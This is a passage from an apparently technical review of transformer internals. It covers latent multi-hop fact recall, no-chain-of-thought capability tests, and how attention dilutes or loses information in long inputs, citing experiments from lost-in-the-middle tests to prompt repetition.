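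The layers where patching succeeded fit the proposed route better. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token worked mostly when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones. In the upper layers, the vector could already encode Lennon, and the lower layers, which the model normally uses to recall facts about a named person, could then supply his wife's name. In all four LLaMA models, patching the last token also corrected more failures than patching the subject. Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may fail mainly at the second hop.

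But the upper-layer vector might already have held "Yoko Ono" as the second-best answer, and with hundreds of pairs to try, one of the patches could easily have made it the top answer. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective at preventing such failures.

### Answers that appear before the first step

In three of the four LLaMA models, on questions they answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity. If the model retrieved the two facts strictly in sequence at that token, the bridge entity (Lennon) would appear before the answer (Yoko Ono). In LLaMA 3 70B, Patchscopes found the answer there at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed in any one question.

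Liu and colleagues looked for such reversals in longer chains, using a benchmark with questions of up to four hops. They tested GPT-J, a model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. Even when a model could answer every single-hop question involved, Llama 3 failed 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of the four-hop ones, while GPT-J failed 56% and 81%.

On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became decodable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of Patchscopes texts least similar to the question, ranked either across all questions (the global filter) or within each one (the local filter).

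| Model, four-hop questions | Filter | First bridge entity at subject | Final answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Global | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Local | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | None | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | Global | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J | Local | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The lead in Llama 3 is 1.4 layers without a filter and 0.2 layers with the global filter. GPT-J has no such lead. Neither model shows an inversion in the averages for two-hop questions, the kind that Biran and colleagues studied.

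Liu and colleagues also counted how often the final answer came first, since averages can hide what happens in individual questions. Among questions for which both entities were decodable in Llama 3, it came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four. The four-hop figure is based on 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%. A few extreme cases therefore can't account for the inversion.

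Noise might explain why final answers appear at lower layers than the first bridge entities. Text that Patchscopes generates from shallow layers often mentions common names, such as countries and cities. If the final answers are more often such names than the first bridge entities are, they will turn up by accident at lower layers. Noise can shift the measured layer considerably. The final answer to Llama 3's four-hop questions appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 without a filter and at layer 10.3 with the global filter. A control would be to decode shallow vectors from unrelated questions and count how often they produce the same answers.

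If the early answers are real, the model must have reached them by association rather than through the chain. Under the reading rule, a vector at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that first forms at layer 6. For instance, a question asking for a country's capital narrows the answer to about 200 cities before the model has worked out which country, and other words in the question can narrow it further.

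Liu and colleagues build their account on this idea. In their view, a model follows several paths to the answer at once, and their probabilities add up:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k + P(direct) × P(answer by direct recall) + other paths

Here p₁ to p_k are the probabilities that each hop succeeds. Suppose the chain has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds 80% of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds 40% of the time. With two hops, the chain contributes 0.45 and direct recall contributes 0.12, or 21% of the total. With four hops, the chain contributes only 0.29, so direct recall's share rises to about 30%. Direct recall should therefore matter more in longer chains and in models that are worse at each hop.

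Their interventions partly support this. In GPT-J, corrupting the low-layer vectors at the last few tokens hurt the answer more than corrupting the subject's vector, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. But only Llama 3 shows the inversion, so the early answers are easiest to see in the model that depends on them less. This makes it doubtful that they explain how Llama 3 gets four-hop questions right.

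Liu and colleagues also explain back-patching differently. They argue that when a model fails, its lower layers have not recalled enough about the later hops, and a vector from a high layer makes up for this. Biran and colleagues would say that the same patch gives a bridge entity that was resolved late access to the lower layers' knowledge. Both explanations predict that moving a vector from a high layer to a lower one helps, and Liu and colleagues report no back-patching experiment that could distinguish between them.

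Editing the vector before moving it could distinguish between these explanations. If the corrected answer depends on Lennon, replacing his direction in the vector with another musician's should make the model name that musician's spouse. If the patch only strengthens a direct association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", the replacement should make little difference. Swaps of this kind in the Claude models show that the intermediate answer matters when a model succeeds, but nobody has combined them with back-patching on failures.

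### How many layers successive lookups need

Theorists study a cleaner version of the problem, in which all the facts are in the text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), define the k-hop induction task as a repeated form of what an induction head does. Take the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last letter is "a". The previous "a" has "b" after it, so the answer for one hop is "b". For two hops, the model starts from that "b", finds the previous "b" and reads the letter after it, which is "c".

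A model can follow k hops in a number of layers that grows with log k instead of k, even though each lookup needs the result of the one before. All positions work in parallel. Each first finds the position one hop away, then reads that position's result to find the position two hops away. Repeating this step reaches four hops, then eight, so sixteen hops need only four doublings after the first lookup. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) uses the same construction to obtain logarithmic depth for a form of attention that needs less computation.

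Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for adding layers. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads and no MLP can't solve the task for k + 1 hops. The proof expresses the question of whether k + 1 bits contain an odd number of ones as a chain of k + 1 lookups. A layer that could follow the chain could therefore tell whether the number of ones is odd, which requires more than k heads.

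By this standard, a 32-layer model has far more depth than two hops require. But the doubling trick doesn't work for the question about "Imagine", because it relies on every intermediate step being a position in the text that can do its own lookup in advance. The question has no token for Lennon, so no position can look up his wife until the model has identified him.

When a model has to recall the facts from its weights, success depends on which layers store them as well as on how many layers the model has. If each fact sat in one random layer, the chance that k facts would be in the order the question needs them would be 1/k!, which is 50% for two facts, 17% for three and 4% for four. Real models spread a fact over several layers, which improves the chance, but the calculation shows why even a deep model can fail when a question needs two facts, and why each additional fact makes the question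 harder.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on two-, three- and four-hop questions. The models learned to answer without writing out steps, but the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

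Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out memorized answers. It reports that models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A low score on invented facts therefore doesn't show that a model can't combine facts from its original training.

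Models learn to combine two facts slowly under ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of various designs and asked them for a birth year that depended on a second person. All the models scored at least 99% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, and most other models were close to guessing. Even the 8-billion-parameter models lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

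### What newer models can do without writing out the steps

The models that Biran and colleagues studied are small and old by current standards, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, using questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that they usually produce first. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

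GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. The newer models did much better, especially when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

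All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but the service might sometimes have hidden the reasoning. The choice of facts also matters. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts.

Each filler number adds a position with the same layers as every other position, so counting to 300 doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can perform. If models failed only because they ran out of layers, filler shouldn't help. The improvement from filler suggests that many failures occur because the model doesn't find a workable route, and that extra positions give it more places to find one.

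Greenblatt also compared questions whose facts a model can recall in parallel with questions whose facts it must recall in sequence. When asked to add two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When asked which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum, they fell to 7% and 36%. Both models can easily name an element when given its number, so the difficulty lies in doing so after computing the sum.

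Recalling the facts is also a large part of the problem. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This fits the theory, in which lookups in the text are easier to chain than facts in the weights.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked each at least 20 times, checking that the model used no reasoning tokens. One group of questions leads from a city to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city less and less directly.

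| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and had few questions. Surnames vary little in length, so guessing the element would sometimes work, and the 20% in the last row may be partly luck. But guessing can't explain the scores in the first three rows.

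Broader tests also show a large change. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, to measure how much a model could work out without leaving a trace for people or monitoring software to read. GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks that take a person about three minutes, and the task length that models could handle at that success rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes on most of the same tests, with much higher scores on chained lookups in particular. The range is wide because Astra gets nearly everything in the tests right.

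Nobody outside OpenAI can trace how Astra does this. Subramani suspects that the model runs some of its layers more than once, which would give it a second chance to recall facts stored in the lower layers. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026), treats that design as a rumour.

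## How information is diluted or lost in long inputs

In a long input, such as a whole book, information from one sentence can fail to reach the last token even when the layers read in the right order. Theorists describe three ways this can happen. A head may spread its attention over too many tokens, two different texts may produce nearly the same final vector, or a token may have too few routes to the end of the text.

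### Dilution

A head's attention weights add up to one, so every token added to the input takes a share from the others. Suppose a relevant token scores δ points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is

weight = e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores as two small Google models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the gap averaged 5.69 across heads, and the widest was 14.78. The table shows the formula's result for both values.

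| Tokens in the input | Weight on the relevant token, gap of 5.69 | Weight on the relevant token, gap of 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

Even in the best case, where every irrelevant token gets the lowest possible score, the average attention head at 10,000 tokens copies 97% of its information from irrelevant tokens.

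Veličković and colleagues proved that dilution is unavoidable if the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores can't exceed some limit δ. Each of the n tokens then gets a weight between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, and both bounds shrink towards zero as n grows. They also proved that every transformer with a fixed vocabulary has such a limit. The model starts from a finite set of embeddings, and its MLPs can't turn a limited range of vectors into an unlimited one. Attention averages vectors, so its output stays within the range of the vectors it averages. The scores therefore stay within bounds that don't depend on the length of the text.

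A small network with one attention head was trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. On inputs of that size, the head attended almost entirely to the largest item. As the number of items doubled repeatedly past 16, the attention weights spread out until they were nearly equal.

For the relevant token to keep half the attention weight, its score's lead over the other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, from 6.9 points at 1,000 tokens to 13.8 at a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same growth and shows that entmax, a replacement for softmax, avoids it because it can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Veličković and colleagues suggest keeping softmax but sharpening it while the model runs. They warn against sharpening it so far that only the top-scoring token counts, since in a long input the top score may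 belong to the wrong token.

### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a result about pairs of texts that are almost the same. One text has n tokens and ends in some token a. The other is identical except that a occurs once more at the end. The theorem assumes that all token vectors stay within fixed bounds and that the effect of position on the attention scores fades to zero with distance. For any ε above zero, however small, there is then a length beyond which

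‖v_n − v*_(n+1)‖ < ε

where v_n and v*_(n+1) are the last-layer vectors at the ends of the two texts. Since the model predicts the next token from these vectors, it will eventually be unable to respond to the two texts differently.

When a head attends to every token equally, each extra token changes its output less as the input gets longer. For a zero followed by nine ones, the head's output is 90% "one", and adding another one raises this to 90.9%. With 99 ones the output is 99% "one", and adding another raises it only to 99.01%. Each later layer then starts from inputs that are already nearly equal for the two sequences.

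Low-precision arithmetic can round nearly equal values to the same number. Models often run in bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In bf16, 0.90 and 0.909 remain distinct, but 0.99 and 0.9901 round to the same value. A model that has to count the ones will then give the same answer for both strings, so at least one answer will be wrong. Compressing a model to even lower precision makes this happen in shorter texts.

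Barbero and colleagues measured the distance between Gemma 7B's last-layer vectors for strings of ones that differed in length by one digit. The distance came close to the limit of the model's precision at about 50 digits. The vectors for strings of varied digits converged at greater lengths. When the model had to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

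The proof depends on the repeated last token. If the two texts ended in different tokens, the residual stream would carry that difference through the layers, and the final vectors wouldn't have to converge. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* says the collapse affects texts that differ in their last token, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### Over-squashing

Barbero and colleagues also studied how strongly each input token can affect the final vector. They borrowed the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between the points of a network. It refers to the loss of information when too much has to fit into one vector. Their bound is

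‖∂y_n / ∂x_i‖ ≤ C × Σ over all paths (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)

The left side measures how much the final vector at the last position, y_n, changes when the embedding at position i changes slightly. A path starts at position i and takes one step per layer, either staying in place or moving to a later position, until it reaches position n at layer L. Each w is the weight of one step. For a move, w is the attention weight divided by a constant that represents normalization, which rescales the vectors at each layer. For a step that stays in place, w is calculated the same way, plus 1 for the residual stream. C is a constant for the whole model.

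An early token has more paths to the last position than a late one because its information can pass through any of the positions in between. For token i of n in a model with L layers, the number of paths is (n − i + L − 1) choose (L − 1). The table lists these counts for five tokens and three layers, and its other columns show each token's share of influence if every position attends equally to all the positions it can read.

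| Position | Paths to the end | Share of influence, attention only | Share of influence, with the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% | 22% |

In the last column, each layer's output is half its input vector and half the attention output. The last token then has much more influence through its single path, because each layer keeps half of the token's vector unchanged. The tokens with the least influence are now near the middle.

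In a model with only attention, the first token gains influence with every layer. Barbero and colleagues proved that, under further simplifying assumptions, the final vector depends only on the first token as the number of layers approaches infinity. They describe this as a limiting case that real models can avoid.

### How far the theorems apply to deployed models

All three results are theorems, but deployed models meet their assumptions to different degrees.

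| Result | Main assumptions | Deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The head reads the whole text, and the gap between scores has a fixed limit | Both hold in full-attention layers, but the limit can be very high |
| Representational collapse | The texts differ by one repeated final token, and the effect of position fades with distance | Few prompts differ in this way, and rotary encoding doesn't fade |
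| Over-squashing bound | Attention weights don't depend on the input, and normalization is a constant | Neither holds |

The dilution theorem has the safest assumptions, but it doesn't give the length at which dilution becomes a problem. In Gemma 7B, the widest gap was 32.74 points. A head with that gap could keep 99% of its weight on one token among a trillion, far more than any model reads. The average gap, 5.82, was almost the same as in the smaller model. Dilution therefore constrains typical heads but could be irrelevant for a few very sharp ones, which may include the retrieval heads. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) notes a similar limit on its own version of the result, which covers only cases where the gap doesn't grow with the number of distant tokens.

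The collapse theorem assumes that the effect of position fades in long inputs, so it doesn't strictly cover rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys without weakening them. Barbero and colleagues show that this assumption matters with an example in which a change of position alters the attention scores by an amount that never fades, and the attention patterns stay different at any length. The measurement in Gemma 7B, which uses rotary encoding, is better evidence than the theorem that collapse happens in practice.

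The over-squashing result puts an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can show that the influence must be small but not that it is large. It also leaves out attention's main function, choosing sources by their content. A late token with one path can still determine the answer if the heads attend to it strongly.

### Copying and counting

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on strings of ones with a single zero at one end. When they asked for the last element of a string that ended in zero, the model began to answer "one" once the string's length reached about 300. It did much better when the zero came first, as the path count would predict. It also improved when they hinted that the answer might not be a one, or replaced the constant string with alternating ones and zeros.

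The collapse theorem doesn't cover this test, because the last element isn't a repeat of the one before. Dilution is a simpler explanation, since the single zero shared attention with hundreds of ones. If so, the hint could have helped by making the heads attend more to unusual elements.

Counting was harder, and Gemini's errors grew quickly with the length of the input, whether it was adding up ones, counting them or counting how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its most common answer was 100, so it seems to have been estimating.

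Current models still fail at exact copying and counting on short inputs. *SepSeq* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-30B had to repeat a list of random numbers exactly. It succeeded every time with up to 256 numbers, in 14% of trials with 257 to 512, and never with more. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that two models copied sequences of repeated items exactly up to 420 and 448 items. Beyond that, one model left out whole blocks and the other duplicated content. The same models could count only up to 352 and 89 items, respectively.

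*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) finds that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters with its reasoning switched off, it sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and sometimes nothing. Across all lengths, it returned 112 empty answers, none of them for random strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on 1,000-token strings that repeat except for occasional random changes.

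Dilution alone can't explain why random strings are easier to copy than repeated ones, because they contain just as many tokens. In a random string, an induction head usually finds only one place that matches the preceding tokens, but in a string of identical characters every place matches, so the model has to track position or length precisely. Collapse would also make repeated strings harder. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that its copying test can't show whether the model loses track while reading, while writing or when deciding to stop.

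*The Position Curse* (2026) finds that models struggle to locate the last few items in a list, even though the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 perfectly counts the items in lists of up to 20.

### Attention sinks

Models put most of their attention on the default tokens that Elhage and colleagues noticed, which seems wasteful if dilution is a problem, because these tokens' small value vectors add almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token, which in many models marks the beginning of the text.

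Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to a sink adds little to the blend. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, which has the smallest value vector.

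They tested the argument in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. But a model always trained with the marker may work badly without it, so some of the spread could come from general damage. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

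The training runs are better evidence. Each model had about 120 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text, but the text was divided into passages of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token passages had almost no attention sinks, and longer passages produced more. All the models predicted text about equally well. A sink also formed at the first token when training didn't use a fixed opening marker, so the position matters more than the marker.

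Larger models have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This agrees with their multi-head version of the path bound, which predicts that larger models need more protection, but three models aren't enough to show that this need causes the extra sinks.

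A head that puts 80% of its attention on a sink at the first token leaves little for the rest of the text, but this isn't necessarily a dilution problem, because there may be nothing relevant for the head to retrieve at that point. Dilution matters in heads that should retrieve information from specific tokens but can't concentrate their attention on them.

### The transformer as a graph

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, a review from late 2025, puts these problems into one framework by treating tokens as points in a graph, with a connection wherever one token can read from another. Research on graph neural networks distinguishes three kinds of failure. In over-smoothing, repeated mixing makes all the vectors alike. In over-squashing, too much information has to pass through one vector. In under-reaching, the network has too few layers to connect two distant points.

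The causal mask makes the first token a "center node", from which information can reach every other token. The review also describes a runway problem, in which the model has many positions to refine information from early tokens but few to refine information from late ones.

This may explain how pause tokens help. These are blank tokens that some researchers add to give a model more computation before it answers. At the start of a text, they could act as attention sinks. At the end, they give the model more positions in which to process the input before answering, and experiments found that they help more there. Greenblatt's filler numbers also came after the question, which fits this explanation.

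The review rules out under-reaching in transformers because every token can attend to every earlier token in a single layer. One layer is enough for a direct read, but the fishing example and the two-hop questions need several steps in sequence, and a model can run out of layers for those. The review has no experiments of its own, so its main contribution is connecting known results.

### Lost in the middle

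In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points.

The effect is now much smaller. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the right one at five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for models with their reasoning mode off.

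| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly worse when the relevant document was in the middle. With 500 questions per language, GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. With reasoning on, the two DeepSeek models that Li and colleagues tested did almost equally well at every position. The test is fairly easy, since they chose the other 19 documents at random and 20 documents is a short input for a current model.

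*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the pattern to the architecture. Before training, queries and keys are random, so each position attends about equally to everything it can read. The causal mask then gives more influence to the first tokens, and the residual stream gives more to the last, as in the five-token table above. Chowdhury derived the exact influence curve, which closely matched that of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, with or without rotary encoding. An earlier analysis that left out residual connections had predicted that all influence would end up at the first token.

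Chowdhury found a similar curve in the trained version of the model, but with spikes where one document ends and another begins. The curve measures how strongly each token can affect the final vector, and Chowdhury does not equate this with the ability to retrieve information. GPT-5.2 presumably also has a causal mask and residual connections, yet its accuracy is nearly flat. The architecture may therefore give models an initial bias that training can largely overcome.

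Training could also create a positional bias. Barbero and colleagues (2024) attribute the advantage of late tokens to training, because recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes work that traces the whole pattern to the retrieval that training requires, and notes that the bias differs between models, tasks and input lengths. In long lists of paired items, weak ordering labels in the middle are another possible cause.

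### When irrelevant text reaches the answer

Long inputs also contain material that shouldn't affect the answer but does. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. If the single word "Asia" precedes "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to answer "Asia".

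Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The distracting words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The effect doesn't require a repeated phrase, unlike an induction head's copying.

They then searched for the heads responsible. For each kind of fact, they trained an on-off switch for each head to favour the right answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. This selected between 30 and 110 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, depending on the kind of fact, with 36 selected for capital cities. The table shows the average rank of the distracting word on test questions not used in the search.

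| Condition | Average rank of the distracting word |
|---|---|
| No distracting context | 1,757 |
| Distracting context | 38 |
| Distracting context, 36 heads off | 1,290 |

Turning these heads off had little effect on recalling other kinds of fact, and reduced accuracy by at most about three points on tasks such as translation and spelling correction. Different kinds of fact involved different sets of heads, with some overlap, so developers could not prevent distraction by removing a single group.

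The right capital ranked first on average in all three conditions, so entrainment in this test moved the distracting word much closer to the top but usually didn't change the answer. Entrainment should matter more when the model is unsure, or when a long input repeats a wrong answer many times. Irrelevant context sometimes helped. For example, Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football" until a sentence about Russian showed that the question was about actual languages.

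### Restoring attention during generation

*DySCO* provides evidence of dilution in a trained model and a way to counteract some of it. In one test, Qwen3-8B was given a long list of connections between points and had to trace a path from one point to another. Each point on the path had only one outgoing connection, so each step only required looking up the next point. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from above 90% to about 20%.

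In most steps, the query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but the attention they gave it fell sharply along with accuracy. The model could still find the right place in the text but retrieved too little information from it.

DySCO uses the ranking to raise the attention, without retraining the model. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the retrieval heads, blending in the averages from earlier steps.
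2. It selects the highest-ranked tokens that together hold at least 95% of that attention, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model with log β added to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, where β is greater than one.

Adding log β multiplies a token's weight by β before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If β is 2 and only one token is selected, its weight rises from, for example, 3% to 5.8%.

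The table compares DySCO with simply sharpening all the attention scores by the same factor.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 67% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B, uniform sharpening | 82% | 68% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B, DySCO | 79% | 71% | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 45% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, uniform sharpening | 59% | 46% | 25% | 2% |
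| Qwen3-8B, DySCO | 65% | 51% | 33% | 2% |

At 16,000 tokens, DySCO recovered 14 points in both models. That is about 30% of the points Qwen3-32B lost between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and a little over a third of those Qwen3-8B lost. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO hardly helped Qwen3-8B. The rest of the loss may come from attention that DySCO failed to restore or from problems other than dilution.

On more realistic tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on tests of finding a passage in a conversation and checking claims about a book. DySCO adds about 4% to 6% to the total computation for a long input, though generating each new token takes about 60% more computation.

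A control with randomly chosen heads suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the best heads. On LongBench v2 with 64,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4% normally, 47.0% when random heads chose the tokens and 51.2% when the retrieval heads did. In the path task at 16,000 tokens, random heads raised accuracy by only one point, compared with 14 for the retrieval heads. Choosing the tokens once and keeping them throughout raised it by only four points, because the model needs a different connection at each step.

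## What repeating the prompt shows about the order of text

The order of the text in a prompt can change the model's answer even when the prompt is short. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt lists its options first, including "oxygen and nitrogen in air", and then asks which of them is a mixture rather than a compound. Because of the causal mask, later text can't change the vectors at the options, so they contain nothing about the question. Attention at the last token can draw on both the options and the question, but the model has to compare them at that position.

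If the whole prompt appears twice, the second list of options comes after the first copy of the question. The tokens in that list can attend to the question, and the last token of the prompt can then attend to options whose vectors already contain information from it.

### What a bad order costs

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 decoder-only models with up to 9 billion parameters on four reading tests. Each item has a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which is about what they scored with no passage.

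Unfamiliarity with the order explains little of this drop, since up to five worked examples in the same order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Failure to retain the options doesn't explain it either, because the models could reproduce them at least as accurately as in the better order. Flan-T5 models, whose encoder reads the prompt without a causal mask, lost only 2.3 points. Older encoder-only models such as BERT lost almost nothing, but their accuracy was close to chance and had little room to fall.

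Ok and Lee then changed what the options could read.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with the options blocked from reading the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with option vectors patched in from the better order | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

Repeating the options recovered 56% of the lost accuracy without changing the model. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret. It pushed accuracy 12 points below the options-first order, in which the options can't attend to the passage either, so the block must also do some other harm.

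With the passage last, models lost 22.4 points when the right answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D. The mask can't explain this difference either, because it hides the passage from all four options equally. Distance may play a part, since D is closest to the passage and to the end of the prompt. The models may also favour the last option when the passage comes last.

### Forty-seven wins and no losses

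Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the simplest repair, sending the whole prompt twice. They used seven commercial models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told them not to reason in writing. They ran three of their seven benchmarks, the multiple-choice ones, both with the question first and with the options first. This gave ten tests per model, or 70 combinations of model and test.

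Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between improvements and reductions. Gains on the multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came before the question, as the missing-context explanation predicts.

The largest gain came from a task designed to show the effect, in which the model gets a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Because the question follows the names, the vectors at the names in the first copy form without the information that position in the list matters, but those in the second copy can include it. A third copy often helped a good deal more on this task.

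Leviathan and colleagues tested whether the extra length caused the improvement by padding the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated version. The padding didn't help. Repetition didn't make the answers longer, and it rarely made them slower, because the model processes the second copy in parallel with the first.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already provides a second copy. In Ok and Lee's experiments, written reasoning roughly halved the performance drop caused by the bad order.

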